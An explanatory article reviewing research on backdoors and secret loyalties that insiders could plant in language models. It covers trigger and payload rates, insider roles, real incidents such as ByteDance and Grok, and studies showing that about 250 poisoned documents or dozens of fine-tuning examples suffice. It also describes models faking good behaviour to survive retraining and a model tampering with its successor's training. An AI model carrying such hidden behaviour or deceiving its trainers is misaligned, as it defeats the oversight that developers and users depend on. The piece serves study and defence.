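# The Risk of Backdoors Planted by Malicious AI Developers

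## What does it mean to misalign a model on purpose?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on the numbers inside it, called weights, of which there are often billions. Developers set the weights indirectly, through training, by choosing what text the model learns from and which of its answers earn a reward. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its legitimate developers and users did not intend. Much of the research on misalignment deals with accidents of training, but a person who helps to build a model can also misalign it deliberately, by teaching it to misbehave under a condition that only that person knows and to behave normally the rest of the time. This hidden, conditional behaviour is called a backdoor, a term from computer security.

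Ordinary software can also contain backdoors, but a reviewer can read its instructions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that a model has no such instructions because it learns its behaviour from patterns in data, and that tampered data leaves no suspicious line of code in the finished product. To see where someone could tamper, it helps to know how a model is made.

### How developers build a model

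*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training process in unusual detail for six models whose weights, training data and code are all public. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data were synthetic, meaning that the team's own software generated them. The people who assemble such data choose the sources, write the filters and set the proportions of the mix. Others write and run the training code, which periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The team published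 380 checkpoints across the six models.

The team next ran a shorter stage of training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, followed by post-training, which makes a model useful and safe. For the largest model, the team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning used some 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the number used before it. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

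The report's list of contributors gives an idea of how many people handle the material. It includes 11 core contributors to the pre-training data, 17 to the data for the middle stage and 30 to the post-training data. Seven of those 30 are also core contributors to evaluation. This overlap is normal in a research team and no ground for suspicion, but it means some of the people who could alter a model also test it.

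Who can tamper with a model depends on the stage of training. Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data to change what a model learns. Outsiders can poison pre-training data because much of it comes from public web pages, but they can't control whether the poisoned text survives the filters. Post-training data is mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally takes an insider, someone with legitimate access to the data, code or weights. An insider can also see how the filters work, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly than data collected from the internet. A cruder method, which they call a model swap, is to train a compromised model elsewhere and replace the real model's weights with those of the compromised one.

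Releasing a model widens access again. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that publish their models. Few people took part in the early stages, and many more did after release. Outsiders supplied datasets and tests and reported bugs in shared software, but a few specialists tended to do the training. A developer at the SpeakLeash Foundation in Poland said its internal team did most of the training because so few people in the country had the expertise. Once an open-weight model is out, anyone can download it, fine-tune or compress it, and upload the altered copy for others to use. A stranger can therefore tamper with a copy, but tampering with the original requires access before release.

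### Trigger and payload

Suppose a company fine-tunes a small model to answer questions about cooking, and an employee secretly adds some training examples in which the customer mentions a lighthouse and the answer rhymes. The finished model answers in ordinary prose for months, until someone writes that they are making breakfast in a lighthouse and gets a rhyming answer. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor. The rhyming is the payload, what the model does once the backdoor is active. The association is stored in the model's weights with everything else it has learned, not as a rule in the company's software.

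Two rates describe such a backdoor:

- P(payload | trigger present): how often the model rhymes when a message mentions a lighthouse.
- P(payload | trigger absent): how often it rhymes when no message does.

The person who planted the backdoor wants the payload to appear at a high rate when the trigger is present, so that it works when needed, and at a rate close to zero otherwise, so that nobody stumbles on it. The first rate is usually called the attack success rate, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) puts it near 1.00 for a working backdoor. The study also measures clean accuracy, the share of questions without the trigger that the model answers correctly, which was about 0.88 for its models. Clean accuracy is closely related to the second rate, but it drops if the tampering damages the model in any way, whereas the second rate rises only if the payload appears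 without the trigger.

If a tester does not know the trigger, their chance of finding the backdoor depends almost entirely on the second rate, *r*, which is how often the payload appears without the trigger. If none of *n* test questions contains the trigger, and each is an independent trial, the chance of seeing the payload at least once is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is one in ten thousand, a thousand questions have about a one in ten chance of exposing the backdoor, and when *r* is zero, such questions cannot expose it, however many the tester asks.

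*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measured both rates on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open-weight Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already showed extreme views that would help that politician. With the condition present, the behaviour appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 test conversations. With the condition absent, it appeared in 2.0%, 1.5% and 2.5%. The conversations without the condition were chosen to resemble it closely, so the rate in everyday use was probably lower still. On ordinary chats, the altered models' choice of words hardly differed from the originals'. Another language model scored the conversations. Checked against 50 hand-labelled conversations,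 it made five mistakes, all false alarms, so the true rates may be a little below those reported. A simpler backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained for comparison, activated almost every time.

### Two meanings of "instrumental"

People who call a model "instrumentally" misaligned sometimes mean one of two different things. One is that a person is using the model as an instrument for hidden ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests safety methods at the AI company Anthropic, calls this model poisoning in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. He includes poisoned pre-training data, fine-tuning that someone does without the developer's knowledge or that a government imposes, and changes that a contributor secretly makes to an open project.

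In the other meaning, the model behaves well during training as a means to a different goal of its own, which it will pursue later. Hubinger calls this deceptive instrumental alignment, and it could arise without anybody wanting it. In another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he compares the model to a job applicant who only wants a wage but professes devotion to the employer. A job interview that selects for professed devotion will pass both sincere and insincere applicants, and training that rewards answers for looking good has the same weakness.

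The cookery assistant has no goal of its own. The backdoor needs only a habit, and any plan behind it is the employee's. A backdoor planted by a malicious developer is therefore a case of model poisoning, which is the subject here.

Although deliberate poisoning and deceptive alignment have different causes, the literature cites the same experiments for both, above all the "sleeper agents" work, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with safety training. The experiments are relevant to both because they start with a model that already has the flaw and test whether standard methods can remove it. Hubinger says explicitly that they do not estimate how likely a model is to acquire the flaw in either way. Some of the models learned only the bad behaviour, which he regards as closer to poisoning, while others also learned to write out reasoning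 about fooling the training process, which he regards as closer to deceptive alignment.

The experiment is more direct evidence about poisoning than about deceptive alignment, because the researchers did roughly what an attacker would do. For deceptive alignment it is a stand-in, and its value depends on whether the models acted on their reasoning or merely repeated it. Hubinger thinks they acted on it, but he suspects they reasoned that way partly because they were instructed to, which would not be true of a model that became deceptive unprompted. He called the evidence "very weak" on whether such models will arise by themselves.

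The two threats also call for different defences, because a planted flaw has a person behind it. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this makes deliberate tampering strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Someone who has compromised one company's model has probably not compromised its rivals', so models from several companies can check each other's work. Defenders can also list the people a tampered model might serve, which the essay estimates at about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider is included. And catching the culprit removes the cause, whereas an accidental flaw may come back with the next training run. "Strictly" seems too strong, though, because a person who plants a flaw, unlike an accident of training, can study the defences and adjust to them.

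### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank deliberate tampering by sophistication. Sabotage is the simplest kind. It makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. A constant bias, such as a slant towards one government's view of the world, is the next step up. Evaluators can find it by asking about the same sensitive topics many times, although they may well disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and removing a bias is harder than noticing it. Backdoors with a fixed trigger and payload are more sophisticated still, and can stay inactive through any test that does not include the trigger. The most sophisticated kind is a secret loyalty, a deliberately instilled, undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group, whom researchers call the principal. This ranking does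 not measure harm, since a mild bias in a model that millions of people consult could do more damage than a backdoor whose trigger never turns up.

Under that definition, a secret loyalty must be both deliberate and undisclosed. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was consulting the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some political questions. xAI described this as unintended, and if so, it was a loyalty of sorts but not strictly a secret loyalty, because it wasn't deliberate. The term also excludes preferences that a developer publishes. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* leaves those to governance, market pressure and public scrutiny, which all depend on somebody knowing about the preferences.

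Secret loyalties vary in two respects. Breadth of activation is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows itself, from a single password to every conversation. Breadth of action is how far the model chooses what to do, from one response settled in advance to whatever would serve the principal best. Suppose the employee at the cookery company wanted to help a certain maker of olive oil:

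| | Action settled in advance | Action left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Recommends the oil when a message mentions a lighthouse | On seeing a password, works out how to help the oil maker with whatever task is at hand |
| **Broad activation** | Recommends the oil in every recipe | Looks for openings in every conversation, and holds back when someone might notice |

The top left is a fixed backdoor and the bottom left is a constant bias. The right-hand column matches a distinction in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) between loyalties that need a password and loyalties that operate all the time. Lamerton and Roger's models fall somewhere in the middle. They were triggered by a type of situation rather than a set phrase, and they composed their own replies, but always to serve one kind of goal.

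How sophisticated a planted misalignment can be depends partly on the model's abilities. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the tampering may be technically identical for a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty, but the loyalty requires a model that can strategise on someone's behalf. Writing in 2026, they judged that current models could not yet do this but might before long. Models have improved a good deal since then. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, size made no visible difference for the narrow kind of misalignment, which the model with 1.5 billion weights learned as readily as the one with 32 billion.

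The attacker has difficulties too, because training can change more of a model's behaviour than intended. Somebody who wants a model to favour one dictator might end up with a model that praises authoritarian governments in general, which would reveal the tampering. The essay on secretly loyal AIs raises this possibility but sees little evidence that it will hinder attackers. Lamerton and Roger's results are more mixed. Their three main models hardly ever favoured the wrong politician, but a comparison model trained on a simpler set of examples did so in 19% of tests, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one.

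A loyalty planted early must also survive later training. The same essay therefore predicts that a serious attacker would want a model that protects its loyalty, if necessary by faking good behaviour while developers try to train the loyalty out. Such a model would be both poisoned and deceptively aligned, serving a person's goals instead of its own.

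## Could one dishonest developer be enough?

One dishonest developer can cause serious harm with a backdoor only if several things go that person's way. The full argument that this could happen has seven premises, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. One person can change what a model learns, or which weights users receive, without help from colleagues. Evidence would come from how developers share out access, and from cases in which one person got round a review.
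2. Someone with that access wants to misuse it. Prosecutions, lawsuits and dismissals give some idea of what insiders have been willing to do.
3. A small amount of tampering is enough. Researchers can test this by varying the number of poisoned examples and the size of the model.
4. The backdoor survives whatever training follows. The obvious test is to plant one and then try to train it out.
5. The developer's checks miss it. The best evidence is a blind trial, in which auditors who do not know what is wrong with a model try to find out.
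6. People use the model for something that matters. Download counts help a little here, but records of which products contain the model would help more.
7. The payload does real harm. Judging this takes an account of what the model can reach, such as a company's code or a patient's records, and of what a bad output could do there.

An argument like this is weaker than its individual steps suggest. Someone who gives each of the seven premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about 21%. At 50% each, the figure falls below 1%. But the premises support one another. A developer who can edit the training data often knows how colleagues will check it, and so is more likely to get past the checks.

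The risk also grows with the number of people, since only one of them has to be dishonest. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of trying to plant a backdoor in a given year, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance is 0.3% a year for 30 people, the number of core contributors to K2-Horizon's post-training data, and 18% for 2,000 people. This value of *p* is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate, but the calculation shows why a company that can trust nearly all its staff still has reason to worry.

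### What each person could change

AI companies rarely publish who can write to which dataset or server, so the case that one person has enough access to plant a backdoor rests mostly on what each job involves.

| Role | What one person could change | What limits them | Who is likeliest to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | The examples or ratings they supply | They cannot see the filters or test the finished model | Reviewers at the supplier, or the developer's data team |
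| Post-training researcher | Datasets, scoring programs and training runs | Colleagues share the data and may train the model further | Teammates who read the data or repeat the work |
| Release engineer | Which weights reach users | They need a compromised model ready to substitute | Anyone who compares the released file with the approved one |
| Executive | Who has access, which checks apply and what staff build | They usually need other people to do the technical work | The staff who carry out the instructions, or the board |

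A data contractor is only partly an insider. Developers pay outside firms for people to write example answers, or to judge which of two answers is better, and use this material in post-training. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to treat such data with extra suspicion, naming Scale AI as an example of a supplier, and call for research into how suppliers could prove that nobody has tampered with it. But contractors do not know which of their examples the developer will keep, what other data the model will be trained on, or whether the finished model has learned anything from their work.

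A post-training researcher has none of these handicaps. They can read the filters, change the data, train a copy of the model and check whether the backdoor works, all as part of an ordinary job. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers handle training data and weights directly and attract far less attention than executives. Teammates are best placed to notice, and some of them may also be running the tests. A researcher is more likely to tamper with the data than to damage the weights by hand, because developers save checkpoints and record how well each one predicts text, which makes crude edits such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise stand out.

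The release engineer could swap in a compromised model at the end, when the finished one goes onto the company's servers or a public download page. This requires no access to the training data, but making the compromised version takes a copy of the original and enough computing power to alter it. A swap is also the easiest of these changes to detect. A file has a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, and Banerjee and Aarne consider comparing fingerprints the most promising defence against a swap. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved model.

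Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as examples of concentrated power without accountability. But all three frauds also depended on the work or silence of many employees, and at Theranos and Enron employees were among those who raised the alarm. An executive who cannot train a model needs somebody who can, and that person must either join the plot or believe a cover story. Executives are a serious threat, but they are poor examples of one person acting alone, at least until AI agents can do the engineering for them.

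The premise about access is therefore most convincing for the post-training researcher, especially in a small project, where one person may choose the data, run the training and upload the result with nobody else in a position to notice a backdoor. In a large company, a dishonest researcher has to get past colleagues who use the same data and may retrain the model afterwards.

### Who would want to?

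Access is dangerous only if somebody wants to abuse it. Banerjee and Aarne compare four kinds of attacker and consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with a leading AI model. States have strategic reasons to do it and the money to keep trying. They have also carried out comparable operations, such as attacking industrial control systems with the malicious software Triton. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure, which could damage diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation. States also have a limited stock of secret software flaws to exploit and may not want to use one up on a minor target.

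Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to plant a backdoor. They have in mind people recruited by foreign intelligence, driven by ideology or acting on a personal grievance. Such a person already has access and knows where monitoring is weak, so an attempt has a good chance of working, but the prospect of prison gives most of them a reason not to try.

Terrorist organisations are also rated moderately likely, but are expected to succeed less often than a state. Most have little money and modest technical skill, which would limit them to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI hacking tools to narrow the gap with states.

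The remaining candidate is a misaligned AI agent. AI companies use their models to write code and hope to automate much of their research, so a misaligned model could one day tamper with the training of its successor and pass on its own goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought that this, like sophisticated secret loyalties, was probably still beyond the models of the time, so this part of the comparison is the most likely to be out of date.

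All of these ratings are judgements supported by reasons but not numbers, and the categories overlap. An intelligence service that recruits an employee combines a state's motive with an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge the overlap, but it matters more than their separate ratings suggest. If a state wants to alter private post-training data, recruiting someone who already works on it is an obvious way to do it, so a high rating for states is also a reason to worry about insiders.

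Their comparison also covers only the most advanced models, because they think smaller and older ones pose limited risk to public safety. The ranking could well be different for a small model, since a state has less to gain from backdooring it and a person with a grudge or a cause may have fewer colleagues who could stop them.

Motive also affects what a person would plant. Somebody angry with their employer wants to harm them, preferably soon, and ordinary sabotage does that better than a backdoor that may stay inactive for years. An ideologue might be content with a constant bias. A foreign intelligence service has more use for a backdoor that it can activate when it chooses. For executives, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, particularly after a sudden leap in AI capabilities, when a chief executive might be tempted to use the company's models to influence policy or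 public opinion for personal ends. A person who would wreck a training run would not necessarily plant a backdoor, which limits what several of the precedents show about backdoors.

### What has already happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an insider secretly planting a backdoor in the weights of a model that people later used, though there have been partly similar incidents.

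ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The company issued a statement that October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The intern worked on the advertising technology team. ByteDance said that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models. Posts had claimed that the intern disrupted training on more than 8,000 advanced chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called exaggerated.

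According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance later sued the former intern, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleged that the intern, a doctoral student, had tampered with the project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The intern was evidently a capable researcher. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that a paper the intern had co-written won a prize from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the field's main conferences.

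If ByteDance's account is right, someone near the bottom of its hierarchy had enough access to interfere with training in two successive months, and did so over a workplace grievance. This is useful evidence that insiders can have both the access and the motive to interfere, although it comes from one side in a lawsuit, a company with an interest in playing down the damage. It doesn't show that an insider can plant a backdoor. The alleged aim was to hinder a project, and repeated failures give colleagues a reason to investigate, whereas a model with a good backdoor appears to work.

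xAI's troubles with Grok in 2025 concerned a model already in public use. Companies usually give a chatbot a set of written instructions, called a system prompt, which it receives before each conversation. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, somebody changed the instructions for Grok's replies on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes what followed: asked to confirm a baseball player's salary, Grok launched into an explanation of claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of them.

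xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that its review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised new checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observes that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Nor was this the first time. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The company has since published Grok's system prompts.

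By xAI's own account, a required review did not stop an unapproved change from reaching a very large audience. This is the best public evidence that a leading AI company's internal controls can fail in the way the access premise requires. But changing a system prompt is much easier than planting a backdoor in weights, and much easier to undo, because a prompt is ordinary text that a colleague can read and correct in minutes. The May change was also easy to notice because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. xAI did not publicly explain who made the change or why, so we can learn little about motive from it.

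The DeepSeek R1 case comes closest to a backdoor in a real model's weights, but the person responsible was an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. They treat this as proof that such attacks already happen, and stress that one person did it alone.

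The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data, so other researchers cannot confirm that the text was in the data or that it caused the behaviour. Users also persuade unpoisoned models to ignore their safety restrictions, which makes it hard to tell a planted weakness from an ordinary one. If the account is correct, it supports the premise that a small amount of tampering can have a large effect, but it is not evidence of what employees can or would do.

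The remaining precedent does not involve AI, but it is the clearest example of a trusted insider planting a backdoor. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program found on most computers that run Linux. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it. Over the next two years, Jia Tan did a good deal of useful work, while other accounts pressed the program's overstretched maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer too, and released two versions with a backdoor in February and March 2024. On affected machines, only the holder of one secret key could use the backdoor to run commands over the internet. In the terms used for backdoored models, a message bearing that key was the trigger and running the command was the payload.

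Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the altered versions had reached the test editions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable editions that most servers run.

In this case, the premises about access and motive both held, and so did the premise that checks would miss the backdoor, until Freund happened to look into a delay. The case also undermines the idea that insiders act only on impulse, since whoever was behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust. Nobody has publicly established who that was, or whether it was one person, and the patience and the supporting accounts have led many security researchers to suspect a team working for a state. A backdoor in an AI model would be harder to detect and analyze.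 Once Freund had raised the alarm, other engineers could take the code apart and work out what it did, but a model has no such code. Altering a model's weights also wouldn't cause the same delay, because the model would still perform the same number of calculations per word.

The lack of a confirmed case in AI is hard to interpret. A successful backdoor would stay hidden, and a company that found one would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. There would also be no confirmed cases if nobody had tried. The lack of cases is slight evidence against clumsy attempts being common, since clumsy tampering tends to be discovered, as it was at ByteDance and xAI, but it provides very little evidence about careful attempts.

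### Are there easier ways to do harm?

One reason to doubt that many developers would plant a backdoor, even if they could, is that outsiders can poison a model without getting a job at the company. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks through public web pages as relatively easy. Outsiders can even influence post-training to a limited extent, because some companies train their models on users' ratings of the answers. Outsiders also have no job at the company to lose, and investigators would have no list of employees to start from.

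The outsider lacks control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning the public web can produce a simple backdoor, but they are unsure whether it could instil a sophisticated secret loyalty, which may need more precise changes than this indirect method allows. An insider can make a change, look at the result and try again. The objection is therefore a good one for simple backdoors, where a defender should probably worry about outsiders at least as much as about staff. It is much weaker for backdoors that have to work in a particular way.

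A second reason for doubt is that a dishonest employee could make more money by stealing. Banerjee and Aarne largely agree, and leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers for that reason. Stolen weights can be sold and ransomware brings in payments, whereas a backdoor earns nothing by itself. They do consider one way to profit from a backdoor, which is to bias a model that investors rely on and bet on the resulting price changes. But the attacker would have to guess how much the model's advice affects trading, time the bets to match and avoid being noticed by financial regulators, and simpler frauds pay better.

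The record so far fits this view. A jury convicted a former Google software engineer of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets after he stole thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI information for the benefit of China (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports on an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI. Researchers see it as a sign that AI companies should control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Both cases concern information leaving a company, not changes to a model.

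Theft and tampering serve different purposes, however. A thief gets a copy of the model, while a person who plants a backdoor gets influence over the copy that everyone else uses. The stolen copy is worth more to a criminal, but a government might want both, and the Google case shows that some employees of AI companies will break the law for a foreign government's benefit. This doesn't mean they would sabotage a model as readily as they would copy a file. Still, the access that lets an employee copy weights or data may also let them make changes, and a company that has failed to stop the copying has little reason to be confident that it could stop tampering.

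### Would the law deter an insider?

The Google engineer's conviction also gives other insiders a reason to hold back, because it shows that betraying an AI company can end in a federal trial. Unlike an anonymous stranger on the web, an employee has a reputation and a career to lose. ByteDance's lawsuit shows that an employer can also seek damages without waiting for a prosecutor. These deterrents probably help explain why Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders below nation-states.

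Research reviewed by the criminologist Daniel Nagin suggests, though, that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Theft leaves an unauthorized copy on a device or in an account that investigators can search, but a backdoor may sit unnoticed for years among the work of dozens of people. By the time anyone finds it, the culprit may have left the company or the country. Deterrence also works less well on someone a foreign government has promised to protect, and it may not work at all on someone who expects the backdoor to put them beyond the reach of the law.

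It is also unclear which law such a person would have broken. Banerjee and Aarne think the US Economic Espionage Act, under which the Google engineer was convicted, clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. The Act protects trade secrets from being altered as well as copied, so it fits a company's private weights better than a model that the developers always meant to give away. Where no foreign government is involved, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but know of no court that has tested it on employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

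Much of hacking law is hard to apply to insiders because it depends on whether access was authorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he used for his job. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A researcher who poisons a dataset they are employed to edit is in much the same position.

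Prosecutors have a better chance under another part of the same law, which makes it a crime to send code or commands to a computer and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who deleted his employer's files before resigning. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court replied that nobody had given him permission to do that particular damage.

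A planted backdoor could plausibly count as harm to a model's integrity in the same sense. A defendant might answer that the model passes every test and works as well as before, or that the offending examples were an honest mistake in a very large dataset. Deleted files are obviously missing, but with a poisoned model the prosecution would have to establish which examples caused the behaviour, who added them, and that the person knew what the examples would do.

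## How much tampering does a backdoor take?

The third of the seven premises, that a small amount of tampering is enough, is the easiest to test. Earlier experiments on pre-training usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, that share is 15.1 billion tokens, or about 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. If a backdoor required a fixed share of the data, planting one would become less practical as models grew.

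### A number of documents, not a share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pre-trained models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

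The payload was gibberish, meaning that the model was supposed to produce random text when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it in a model fresh from pre-training, whereas many other payloads can be measured only after fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of *T* tokens, it is exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ*), where *pₜ* is the probability that the model assigned to token *t*. If the model assigned every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50.

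The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is already enough to make the text visibly garbled. The smallest model was the hardest to poison with 250 documents. Charts Anthropic published with its summary of the study show that model's perplexity rising by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger ones. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

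The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table starts from the 250 documents that worked on the smallest model and shows how many an attacker would have needed if success depended on the poisoned share of the training data.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | One poisoned token in about | Documents needed to keep the share constant |
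|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 | 5,400 |

As a dataset grows, the attacker still needs the same 250 documents, but defending against them gets harder. A bigger dataset draws on more sources, any of which could let poisoned text in, and the 250 documents are harder to find in it.

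Using 20 times as much clean text does not dilute the poison, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on it therefore does little to weaken the association between trigger and payload. Larger models also learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues think may offset any dilution that does occur.

General damage to a model, as opposed to a backdoor, follows a different rule. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model became at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned fraction of its data, ε, increased. They defined the damage as Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a clean one) − 1, and found that it roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε*ᵃ*. In the simplest theory *a* would be 2, because a fully trained clean model is at a smooth minimum of error, and poison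 moves it away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, which raises the error in proportion to ε². The exponents in their experiments were not whole numbers, and the researchers suspect that rare but informative examples in the data are the cause.

Whatever the exact exponent, the predicted damage depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows tenfold, ε falls tenfold and the predicted damage falls by a factor of 10*ᵃ*. This is a rough guide, because both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker has to outweigh all of its clean data, which planting a backdoor doesn't require. The backdoor also has little effect on ordinary performance. When Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on a model with a different backdoor,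 its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's on every test.

### Dozens of examples in fine-tuning

The post-training researcher looked like the most dangerous insider in the comparison of jobs. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment in post-training, where datasets are much smaller, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

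They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the formula they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples required grows as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset, so it hardly increases as the dataset grows. Other formulas would fit the results about as well. In one set of runs, the number required ranged from 20 to 90, depending on a setting that the developer controls.

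How much these low numbers help an attacker depends on whether the attacker can already edit the training data. Anthropic argues that they are less useful than they look, because the hard part has always been getting chosen text into a company's training data at all, not producing enough of it. This is a fair point about outsiders, but an insider who edits the dataset could add 9,000 examples about as easily as 90. A low number helps the insider avoid suspicion, because colleagues who look through the data are less likely to come across the examples, and an odd handful is easier to explain away as a mistake.

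### Are small models harder to poison?

The gibberish experiment gave small models a slight advantage at most. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One dataset taught the models to answer dangerous requests, and another taught them to disparage a particular politician. The third planted a backdoor that made a model write insecure code under one condition and secure code otherwise. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score each model had received before fine-tuning.

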